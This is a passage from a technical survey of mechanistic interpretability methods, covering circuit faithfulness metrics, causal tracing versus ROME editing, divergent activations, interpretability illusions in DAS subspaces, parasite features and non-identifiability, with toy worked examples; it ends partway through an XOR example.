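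Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for localisation. A head that raises the logits of all names equally leaves the difference between two names unchanged, so its effect doesn't appear in the results. This makes the metric useful for studying why the model chose "Mary" over "John", but less so for studying why it produced a name at all.

### One circuit with many faithfulness scores

The same choices affect scores for whole circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six decisions that go into such a score, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to replace whole components or single connections. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six decisions in the same way.

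Miller and colleagues then rescored the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had got 87% by replacing whole heads with mean activations, except at the positions where the circuit uses them. Replacing connections instead of heads raised the score, and the median was well above 100% when the replacement followed the circuit's token positions. This means the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because the circuit is defined by connections at particular positions, so this version of the test matches it best. Replacing activations at every position lowered the scores. Using activations from single sentences instead of means also lowered them, though the difference was not statistically significant for connections. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

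A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores with the second.

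Some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extremes are mostly harmless. Their score divides the circuit's response to a change of input by the full model's response, and they find that it tends to be worst where the full model responds weakly, because a small error then becomes a huge percentage. This explains the outliers well, but it doesn't explain why Miller and colleagues' median scores changed with the ablation method, or why the scores for the middle half of their prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points.

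None of these methods gives a circuit's one true score, because which connections belong in the circuit depends on what counts as part of the task. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew, because a program called Tracr had compiled it from source code. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads receives information directly from the input but uses only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so by this test the connection doesn't belong in the circuit. Replacing it with zeros removes the positions and breaks the model, so by this test the connection does belong. Three automatic search methods had earlier appeared to fail on this model and a similar one. They had used or approximated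 replacements from other inputs, while the reference circuit assumed zeros. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once they searched over connections and used the same kind of replacement as the reference.

### How much a circuit depends on the sample

Even when the method is fixed, the result depends on which prompts the researcher uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran exact patches on the connections of GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

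To find out how this affects circuits, they resampled their prompts with replacement 100 times and repeated the search each time, using a gradient-based method. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 0.8.

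Changing the method can alter the circuit further. Méloux and colleagues studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the task of continuing with a later year. Using mean activations, they found a circuit of 28 connections. Using activations from corrupted prompts, they found one of 16, all of which were among the 28 (an overlap of 0.571), so the two results are compatible. But when they used corrupted prompts and also summarised each connection's scores by their median instead of their sum, they found a circuit of 10 connections, only three of which were among the 28 (an overlap of 0.086). All three circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so this measure gives no reason to prefer one.

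Some of this instability comes from the approximation. The usual gradient method moves the input in steps from corrupted to clean and gives each step's gradient equal weight. Wu, Tonin and Cevher weight each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. The circuits they found on separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as with equal weights, and often more.

A better estimate doesn't help if the model uses different circuits for different prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit for each subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Méloux and colleagues found that rephrasing prompts changed circuits less than resampling did, with an overlap of 0.799, but they did not rephrase the agreement prompts. For agreement,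 averaging over templates may produce a circuit that the model doesn't use for any single template.

### Causal tracing and the editing dispute

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing with noise to argue that MLPs in the middle layers store facts. Their evidence about MLPs came from restoring several adjacent layers together. When Zhang and Nanda restored the layers one at a time, again with noise, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak. The peaks for windows of three, five and ten layers were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may work together, or restoring several at once may keep out corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. In either case, the peak measures the effect of restoring the whole window rather than any single layer.

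Meng and colleagues also offered evidence from ROME, their editing method, which changes one weight matrix in one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, such as a different city for the Space Needle. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject. At that token, edits to the middle layers were best both at changing the answer across other wordings and at leaving similar subjects unaffected. They took this agreement with causal tracing as confirmation that those MLPs store the facts.

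That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knows. They measured how much of the right answer's probability they recovered by restoring a window of five MLP layers. They then edited the fact at the same place and measured how far the probability of the new answer rose. If editing works best where the model stores a fact, the two measurements should be positively correlated. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

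The correlation is small partly because ROME's scores varied little across layers, which left little for tracing to predict. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. These high scores also undermine the use of editing to confirm where a fact is stored, because if an edit succeeds at almost any layer, its success at one layer is no evidence that the fact was there.

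Hase and colleagues also tried to make the editing and tracing experiments more alike. In one variant, they edited the model to give the right answer to a prompt with a noised subject, as restoring an activation does in causal tracing. Tracing results were then related to editing success, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

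The results are compatible because they concern different interventions. Causal tracing shows that restoring certain activations is enough to recover an answer after noise has garbled the subject, while editing shows that changing certain weights is enough to produce a different answer to an intact prompt. A new signal written at one layer could override a fact that the model retrieves elsewhere. Hase and colleagues still regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to study where information appears during a run, but they reject using it to choose the layer to edit.

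### States the network never produces

Replacing activations with noise or zeros obviously departs from a network's normal operation, but subtler methods do too. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues call a patched activation divergent if it is meant to represent class $K$ but lies outside $\mathcal{S}_K$, the set of activations that inputs of class $K$ produce at that layer.

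Divergence can arise even when both activations come from the same class. Suppose a class's activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin, so it lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinate axes contains the result of every possible swap.

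Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models for three methods: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and the price-comparison swaps of Boundless DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the intervened activations were farther from the natural ones than two natural sets were from each other. This was true even of the autoencoder's reconstructions, which are supposed to leave the activation unchanged. They stress that these distances show only that divergence is common and do not invalidate the methods.

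#### A hidden pathway

Their main example shows how divergence can mislead. A layer with four activations $h_1, \dots, h_4$ feeds three units:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers A if the units' sum is positive and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

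| Activation | $h$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

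The patch changes the answer to A in both cases, but in case 1 the change comes entirely from $u_3$, which is zero for every natural activation. Grant and colleagues call such a part of a network a hidden pathway. An experimenter who saw only the outputs would wrongly conclude that the patch had used the network's normal way of recognising A.

As a check, they move each patched activation to the nearest weighted average of natural A activations. The answer then returns to B, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the original change. The last row of the table, which is not in their paper, weakens that inference by showing that an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. In both cases the nearest weighted average is the midpoint of the two A activations, which the network doesn't classify as A either.

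#### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A patched activation can diverge from the model's usual activations without affecting the output. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, then adding any vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ leaves the product unchanged, however unusual the new activation is. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to all the later layers together. A change is behaviourally null over a set of activations if adding it to any of them leaves the output unchanged. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, a swap that changes its size but not its sign can create a previously unseen combination of values without affecting the output.

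They call divergence pernicious when it activates hidden pathways or causes dormant changes, which have no visible effect in the contexts tested but alter the output in others. They illustrate a dormant change by adding a third answer, C, to the small network. Support for C depends on $u_3$ and a context value. Without the patch, case 1 of either class produces C only when the context value exceeds 1.25, but once the patch activates $u_3$, a value above 0.75 is enough. Tests that use only context values below 0.75 would miss this difference, and nobody can test every context.

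Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A change $v$ with $Wv = 0$ is harmless to a claim about the layer's output, but it can undermine a claim about individual weights, because the products of weights and activations change even though those changes cancel in the sum. A hidden pathway is consistent with the claim that a patch changes the answer, but it refutes the claim that the network ordinarily reaches the answer that way.

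#### A training remedy

Grant and colleagues propose to reduce divergence while learning the alignment. For each swap, they average natural activations with the variable values that the patched activation should have. They then add a term to the DAS training loss that penalizes the distance between the patched activation and this average. On the price-comparison task, small penalties reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

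Another version applies the penalty only to the directions assigned to variables and replaces the usual DAS loss. On artificial activations with ten classes, it reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA on held-out classes was 0.997 with the usual loss and 0.999 with the penalty. Alignments trained with the penalty also transferred better to groups of classes absent from training. Across runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in transfer accuracy.

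This is encouraging evidence that staying close to natural activations helps an alignment generalise, though the transfer results come only from a small artificial task. The penalty also treats harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The algorithm under test determines which natural activations are averaged to make the targets, so the targets will be wrong if the algorithm is. Averaging can also change the class, since the network in the example above doesn't classify the average for class A as A.

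### Whether an intervention has to be natural

Some interventions that leave the natural distribution are still useful. Grant and colleagues point out that a researcher who believes a direction has no effect may want to push it outside its usual range to check. Unnatural states can also reveal real mechanisms, such as the backup name movers' response to a knockout, even if no ordinary sentence triggers them.

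Causal abstraction depends on states that don't occur naturally. In the three-bit AND network, for example, an intervention can make "A AND B" true while A is false. If experimenters allowed only combinations of values that some input produces, interventions would add little to a behavioural test.

Unnatural interventions are therefore good evidence about what a network can do, but they need a further argument to support claims about what it normally does. Part of that argument can be a check that the patch activates only units that are also active on natural inputs of the intended class. This check easily detects $u_3$, but it is harder to apply to current language models because their activation functions rarely output exactly zero. Grant and colleagues say they have no principled method for deciding which divergences harm a given claim.

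## Subspaces that control the output without being used

A learned direction can pass an interchange test through a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. To pass, the direction's value only has to differ between the base and the source, and changing that value has to change the output. These two properties can come from unrelated components of the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call the result an interpretability illusion.

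### A swap along the diagonal

Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates, and only the second affects the output. The activation is (1, 0) on one class of inputs and (−1, 0) on the other. The component therefore doesn't help distinguish the classes, because the first coordinate has no effect on the output and the second, which could affect it, is always 0.

A researcher now swaps the diagonal direction, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from (1, 0) into (−1, 0). The source's value along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the base's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so they differ by $\sqrt{2}$. The patched activation is

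$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, so the output changes. No other swap between these two activations along the original coordinates does this:

| Copied from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) | Result | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | unchanged |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | unchanged |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | unchanged |
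| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | changed |

Swapping along the diagonal can even give 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the hypothesis that this component stores the class, although replacing the whole component never changes the answer. This happens, for example, if the answer is the sign of a total that adds the component's second coordinate to the rest of the network's contribution, which is 0.5 for the first class and −0.5 for the second. A diagonal swap between the classes raises or lowers the total by 1, which always produces the source's answer, and a swap within a class changes nothing.

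Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged, like the first coordinate here. They call a direction dormant if swapping its value between ordinary inputs has almost no effect but some other value would change the output, like the second. For a disconnected and a dormant direction at right angles, the illusory direction is

$$v_{\text{illusory}} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

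Patching along an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions moves the activation along the dormant direction by half the difference between the two inputs along the disconnected direction. Makelov and colleagues prove that this mixture has the largest effect.

### An idle MLP in the IOI task

MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 numbers, and an output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ maps them to the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The matrix therefore has a null space, the subspace it maps to zero, of at least 2,304 dimensions. The directions orthogonal to the null space form the row space.

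Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the IOI signal that determines which of the two name positions in the first clause the name movers avoid. They patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". A successful patch makes the model output "John".

They searched for one direction in the hidden activation of the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. Both locations are between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. For the residual stream, they counted as relevant only the 192 dimensions that the three name movers' queries can read, and treated the rest as the null space. Wang and colleagues had not found that the layer 8 MLP contributed significantly to the task.

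The table shows what share of the logit difference each patch removed, and how often the model's prediction flipped to the wrong name. Removing 100% makes the two names' logits equal on average.

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Layer 8 MLP, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| – its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
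| – its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| – its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| – its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but replacing one direction inside it removed nearly half the logit difference. Most of that effect depended on the direction's null-space part, which can't affect the output by itself. In the residual stream, replacing the whole activation, the DAS direction or only that direction's row-space part had similar effects.

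Other measurements of the MLP fit the two-coordinate example. Natural activations differed between the two name orders much more clearly along the null-space part of the direction than along the row-space part. The two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture. The MLP ordinarily writes only a weak position signal, but after the patch it wrote a strong one.

Makelov and colleagues tested each direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which shows that the effect doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about the task.

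### Checks on a learned direction

Makelov and colleagues don't conclude that DAS is useless, since it also found the direction in the residual stream, which they regard as faithful. They recommend searching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no signal at that position can go around the patch, and checking more than the final output. Their own experiments supply four checks:

1. Patch the whole component and see whether the effect survives.
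2. Remove the part of the direction that later layers can't read, and patch along what remains.
3. Compare how widely natural activations spread along the two parts.
4. Find out which components write to the direction and which ones read it.

The whole-component check can reject a good direction unless the paired inputs differ only in the variable under study, as the IOI pairs here do. In the two-neuron AND network, for example, copying both neurons failed because it also copied the second input bit.

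The residual-stream direction does well on the fourth check. The S-inhibition heads write to it, as the IOI circuit predicts. To find what the name movers read, Makelov and colleagues computed the gradient of these heads' attention scores, the direction that most strongly shifts their attention from one name to the other. This gradient, computed without DAS, had a cosine similarity of about 0.78 with the DAS direction, compared with roughly 0.03 for two random vectors.

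### Facts and edits

A general argument suggests that many MLPs contain illusory directions. Suppose two components exchange a signal through the residual stream, and an MLP between them plays no part in the exchange. The MLP's output matrix usually has full rank, so some dormant hidden direction could write that signal. The MLP computes its hidden activation from a stream that contains the signal, so traces of the signal are likely to appear in the matrix's null space. Makelov and colleagues support both steps with theoretical and empirical arguments, but they demonstrated the complete illusion on only two tasks.

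Their second task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They looked for a direction in an MLP that, when patched from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in", would make the model answer "Rome". They used DAS to find directions that changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the null-space part. Patching the whole MLP activation hardly changed the logits of the two cities.

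This also helps explain why ROME can edit a fact at almost any layer, as Hase and colleagues found. ROME changes an MLP's output matrix from $W$ to $W + ab^{\top}$. For a hidden activation $x$, the edit adds $(b^{\top}x)\,a$ to the MLP's output, so the amount of $a$ written to the residual stream is proportional to $x$'s component along $b$. Before the edit, the MLP may never have written $a$, and the component along $b$ may have had no effect on the answer.

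To test the connection, Makelov and colleagues built a one-dimensional intervention on the hidden activation to imitate each ROME edit. The match was close in layers 20 to 35. They scored each intervention by the fraction it achieved of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. When they removed the null-space part, every score was below 0.001. Using a dormant pathway is not a flaw in ROME, because an edit is supposed to change the model.

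### The dispute over the null space

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". Their main argument starts from the second check in the list above. They interpret this check as classifying a direction as illusory if patching along it works but patching along its row-space part works much less well.

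Earlier layers determine which activations occur, and those activations need not avoid the null space, the directions that don't affect later layers, so a faithful representation will usually overlap it. If such a representation can fail the check, then the check can reject good explanations, and reliance on the null space can't prove that an explanation is wrong.

To show that a faithful direction can fail, Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden units, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Both sides agree that $h_3$ carries the signal. But the direction of $h_3$ splits into a null-space part and a row-space part:

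$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)$$

Patching $h_3$ from the input 5 into the input 1 changes the output to 5. Patching along the row-space part changes it only to 1.8, a fifth of the way. Patching a single unit is ordinary activation patching, so the objection would apply to that method too.

This calculation is flawed because the formula for a swap requires a direction of length 1, and the row-space part has length 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 removes the discrepancy. Wu and colleagues note that the original experiments do rescale it, but they claim that this would make the discrepancy larger. The table compares $h_3$ with the illusory direction, which is halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The table's rescaled results and its value of 2.6 for the illusory direction are not in either paper.

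| Direction patched from 5 into 1 | Output | Row-space part, not rescaled | Row-space part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions fail the check without rescaling, and the faithful one does worse, but both pass with rescaling. The check can't distinguish them because this network outputs a single number, so its row space is one-dimensional and the directions' projections onto it differ only in length. The check can be informative for GPT-2's MLP, whose row space has up to 768 dimensions.

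Even with this correction, a subspace can overlap the null space and still be faithful. Suppose the natural activations in the two-coordinate example are instead (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with the first coordinate still disconnected. The diagonal overlaps the null space as much as before, but it is now faithful. Swapping it gives the same result as swapping the whole activation, and copying only the second coordinate has the same effect on the output. In the original example, the diagonal was unfaithful because the second coordinate never varied on natural inputs, not because it overlapped the null space.

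Wu and colleagues also doubt the experimental evidence. The directions in MLP layers flipped at most 4.2% of predictions on IOI, much less than the accuracy they routinely get with DAS, so they consider this a failure to find any relevant structure. The original paper anticipates this objection. Several heads share the position signal, so one component can be important without flipping an answer by itself. For example, three components that each removed half of the logit difference would flip the answer together. This is a fair defence of the logit measure, but a researcher who judged the MLP direction by its IIA would not have been misled. Factual recall is a stronger example because the patches there did change answers.

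Researchers disagree more fundamentally about what counts as unused. In the original two-coordinate example, swapping the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives $(0, -1)$, which pushes the output the opposite way. One could therefore describe the component as storing the class twice, in two directions whose effects cancel. Wu and colleagues similarly compare the three-unit network to computing $x - x + x$. They would regard confirmed cases in language models as interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

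Makelov and colleagues concede that in their toy network the distinction is artificial, since rotating the hidden units makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one. They also can't rule out cancelling signals in a real MLP, but they think them unlikely for three reasons:

- A suitable direction exists even when the MLP's weights are random.
- Strong signals that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common.
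- The same reasoning would imply that every MLP between two communicating components takes part in the task.

Wu and colleagues can still claim that overlap with a null space doesn't discredit a representation, and that the network's response to a patch is a real fact about the network. The evidence from the layer 8 MLP still supports the claim that a successful patch doesn't show what a component contributes in ordinary runs, but this claim treats an MLP as a meaningful unit. If researchers may mix coordinates from an MLP with coordinates from the rest of the residual stream, it becomes unclear what calling the MLP idle means. Makelov and colleagues defend treating the MLP as a unit by citing evidence that attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work.

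Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version's abstract still refers to illusions, but attributes them to "naïve approaches to subspace interventions".

### Parasite features

An alignment can mislead in the same way without using a null space. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. A direction in one layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose we add a neuron to that layer that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But swapping the subject's gender along a direction at 45° to both the new neuron and the number direction can change the verb's number.

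The added neuron is disconnected, as in the earlier illusion, but Sutter and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to be. Trained models already contain directions that separate inputs by gender, and may use them for other purposes, such as choosing between "he" and "she". The direction that controls the verb may also be active on ordinary inputs. A parasite feature joins two such directions when they are causally independent, so that a difference along one produces a change along the other.

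Sutter and colleagues don't define causal independence formally, but they propose two conditions, either of which should generally be sufficient. One is that the directions represent unrelated features of the data, as gender and verb number do here. The other is that the directions don't interact inside the model, so moving along the first doesn't shift the point at which the second changes the output. On this account, the illusions that Makelov and colleagues describe are a special case.

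### When a linear map can join two directions

Sutter and colleagues give three assumptions under which an invertible linear map can create a parasite feature:

1. Steerability: there is a direction $\psi_S$ and a threshold $\delta_S$ such that the network gives one output whenever the activation's value along $\psi_S$ is above $\delta_S$, and the other output whenever it is below $-\delta_S$.
2. Discrimination: there is a direction $\psi_D$ and a threshold $\delta_D$ such that all activations from one class of inputs have values above $\delta_D$ along $\psi_D$, and all those from the other class have values below $-\delta_D$.
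3. Sufficient separation: the two directions are not parallel, and

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_S}{2\,\delta_D}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance between any natural activation and a steering threshold, $\varepsilon_{\text{max}}$ is the largest absolute value that any natural activation has along $\psi_S$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference along $\psi_D$ between two activations of the same class.

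The proof relies on a freedom that rotations don't have. When a researcher swaps one coordinate of a linear map, the patched activation is

$$h = h_b + \big(r^{\top}(h_s - h_b)\big)\,w$$

The swap reads the difference between source and base along $r$ and writes it along $w$. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same direction, but a general linear map can read along $\psi_D$ and write mostly along $\psi_S$, multiplying the difference by a factor $k$. The factor must be small enough that swaps within a class don't cross a steering threshold, and large enough that swaps between classes do. The third assumption guarantees that such a factor exists.

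For example, suppose both thresholds are 1, activations of the same class differ by at most 0.2 along $\psi_D$, and every activation is between 2 and 3 away from zero along $\psi_S$. Then $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is 1 and $\varepsilon_{\text{max}}$ is 3, so $k$ must be between 2 and 5. With $k = 3$, a swap within a class moves the activation by at most 0.6 along $\psi_S$, which is too little to reach a threshold, but a swap between classes moves it by more than 6, which is enough to take even an activation at −3 past the upper threshold.

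A second theorem covers rotations, which can't amplify the difference. It requires the classes to be much further apart, with $\delta_D > \varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_S$. In the example, $\delta_D$ would have to exceed 4. The spread within a class along $\psi_D$ plus the spread along $\psi_S$ must also be less than $2\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$. (The proof uses the difference between the two directions, which pushes the output the wrong way. Their sum gives the stated result.)

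Both theorems also require the network's ordinary outputs to match the algorithm's, a condition the assumptions leave out. Patching activations from an input into a run on the same input changes nothing, so no alignment can reconcile a network that answers "is" with an algorithm that answers "are" on that input.

### Gender and verb number in Pythia-1B

Sutter and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-1B with an ungrammatical algorithm that uses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one. All the subjects were singular, as in "The woman next to the counter", so the model ordinarily prefers "is" for both genders. The researchers trained swaps between genders to change the verb and swaps within a gender to leave the model's preference unchanged. The experiment therefore tests whether gender can be made to control the verb, not whether the model meets the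 full definition of abstraction for this algorithm.

One experiment compared two alignment maps in the residual stream at the subject's last token. The first was the usual rotation, with a single direction. The second added a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates and swapped one of the resulting values. On held-out sentences, the second map gave gender strong control over verb number across layers, while rotation alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

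Rotations aren't always weaker. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 with the extra linear step and by about 8 without it. In GPT-2 medium, the two maps did about equally well, multiplying the odds by about 12 and 13.

Another example makes a sentence's topic control the sentiment label the model gives it. Llama-3.1-8B reads a sentence such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and classifies its sentiment as positive or negative. A swap from a sentence about breakfast with the same adjectives is meant to make "negative" more likely, although both sentences are positive. Over held-out swaps between food and entertainment, the odds of the intended label against the other rose by a factor of about 37.

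Nobody would propose that a model judges sentiment by whether a sentence is about food, so these parasite features would not mislead anyone. A parasite feature can mislead researchers when it matches a hypothesis they already find plausible.

### The carried digit in Llama

One such hypothesis is that Llama-3.1-8B represents the carried digit when it adds two-digit numbers. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues includes this digit as a candidate variable, and DAS with rotations had found it only weakly. Since 18 + 11 has no carry, swapping its carry value into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. When Sutter and colleagues added the extra linear step, such swaps succeeded, and they worked best at layer 20.

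This could mean that rotations were too restrictive to find a real variable. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to change the answer by other amounts. The swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 9. A trained map can thus make information about the carried digit change 91 to 84 as well as to 81, even though a carry can only change a sum by 10. Success with 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a carried digit.

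Sutter and colleagues also moved test prompts to points throughout the two-dimensional space defined by these coordinates and recorded how the output changed. In both the carry task and the gender task, the natural activations formed two clusters along one diagonal, and both clusters lay where the output did not change. The output changed along the other diagonal, so the direction that separated the inputs was not the one that controlled the answer.

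As a control, they trained the same kind of map on ordinary subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B. Here, sentences lay in the region that produced the verb form matching their subject, whether singular or plural. The direction that separated the inputs could be aligned with the direction that controlled the output.

The position of the natural activations is better evidence than the right angle between the diagonals, because an invertible linear map can change that angle but can't move a cluster from one output region to another.

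The carry result also shows a limit of the earlier advice about bottlenecks. Sutter and colleagues worked in the residual stream at the last token, the kind of place that Makelov and colleagues recommend. Signals at that position can't go around a patch there, but the alignment can still join two unrelated directions inside the stream. Removing a null-space part wouldn't necessarily expose such a pair either, because later layers may read both directions for other purposes.

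Finally, Sutter and colleagues removed the learned two-dimensional subspace from the residual stream at layer 20. The model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a reported variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The learned subspace seems to matter slightly more than a random one, but the model can add almost perfectly without it.

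Sutter and colleagues caution that this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the subspace is unused, because language models can compensate for removed components, as research on self-repair found. A parasitic alignment also does not show that Llama doesn't represent a carried digit.

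## Many explanations for one network: non-identifiability

In Llama-3.1-8B, trained maps made the carried digit change an answer by 10, but also by amounts that no carry could produce. If incompatible explanations all pass a test, passing it doesn't show which of them is right.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited evidence of the available kind would determine its value. For example, you can't recover two numbers from their sum, however many times you are told it. An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only candidate that meets the criteria researchers have set. Testing more swaps makes an estimate of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) more precise, but it can't distinguish between two algorithms that both match the network on every possible swap. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore lists non-identifiability separately from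 estimation error, and also from misspecification and from a mismatch between what a method estimates and what its user claims.

### Four kinds of multiplicity

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own criteria guarantee a unique explanation of a given behaviour. They consider two strategies. One finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did for indirect object identification (IOI). The other starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the activations, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does. Each strategy can return more than one answer in two ways:

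- several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour;
- one circuit can have several interpretations;
- several algorithms can align with the same network;
- one algorithm can align with several locations in the network.

A network with four hidden units is enough to show all of these. It takes two bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, a function called XOR:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

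The output is 1 if $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$ exceeds 0.5.

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

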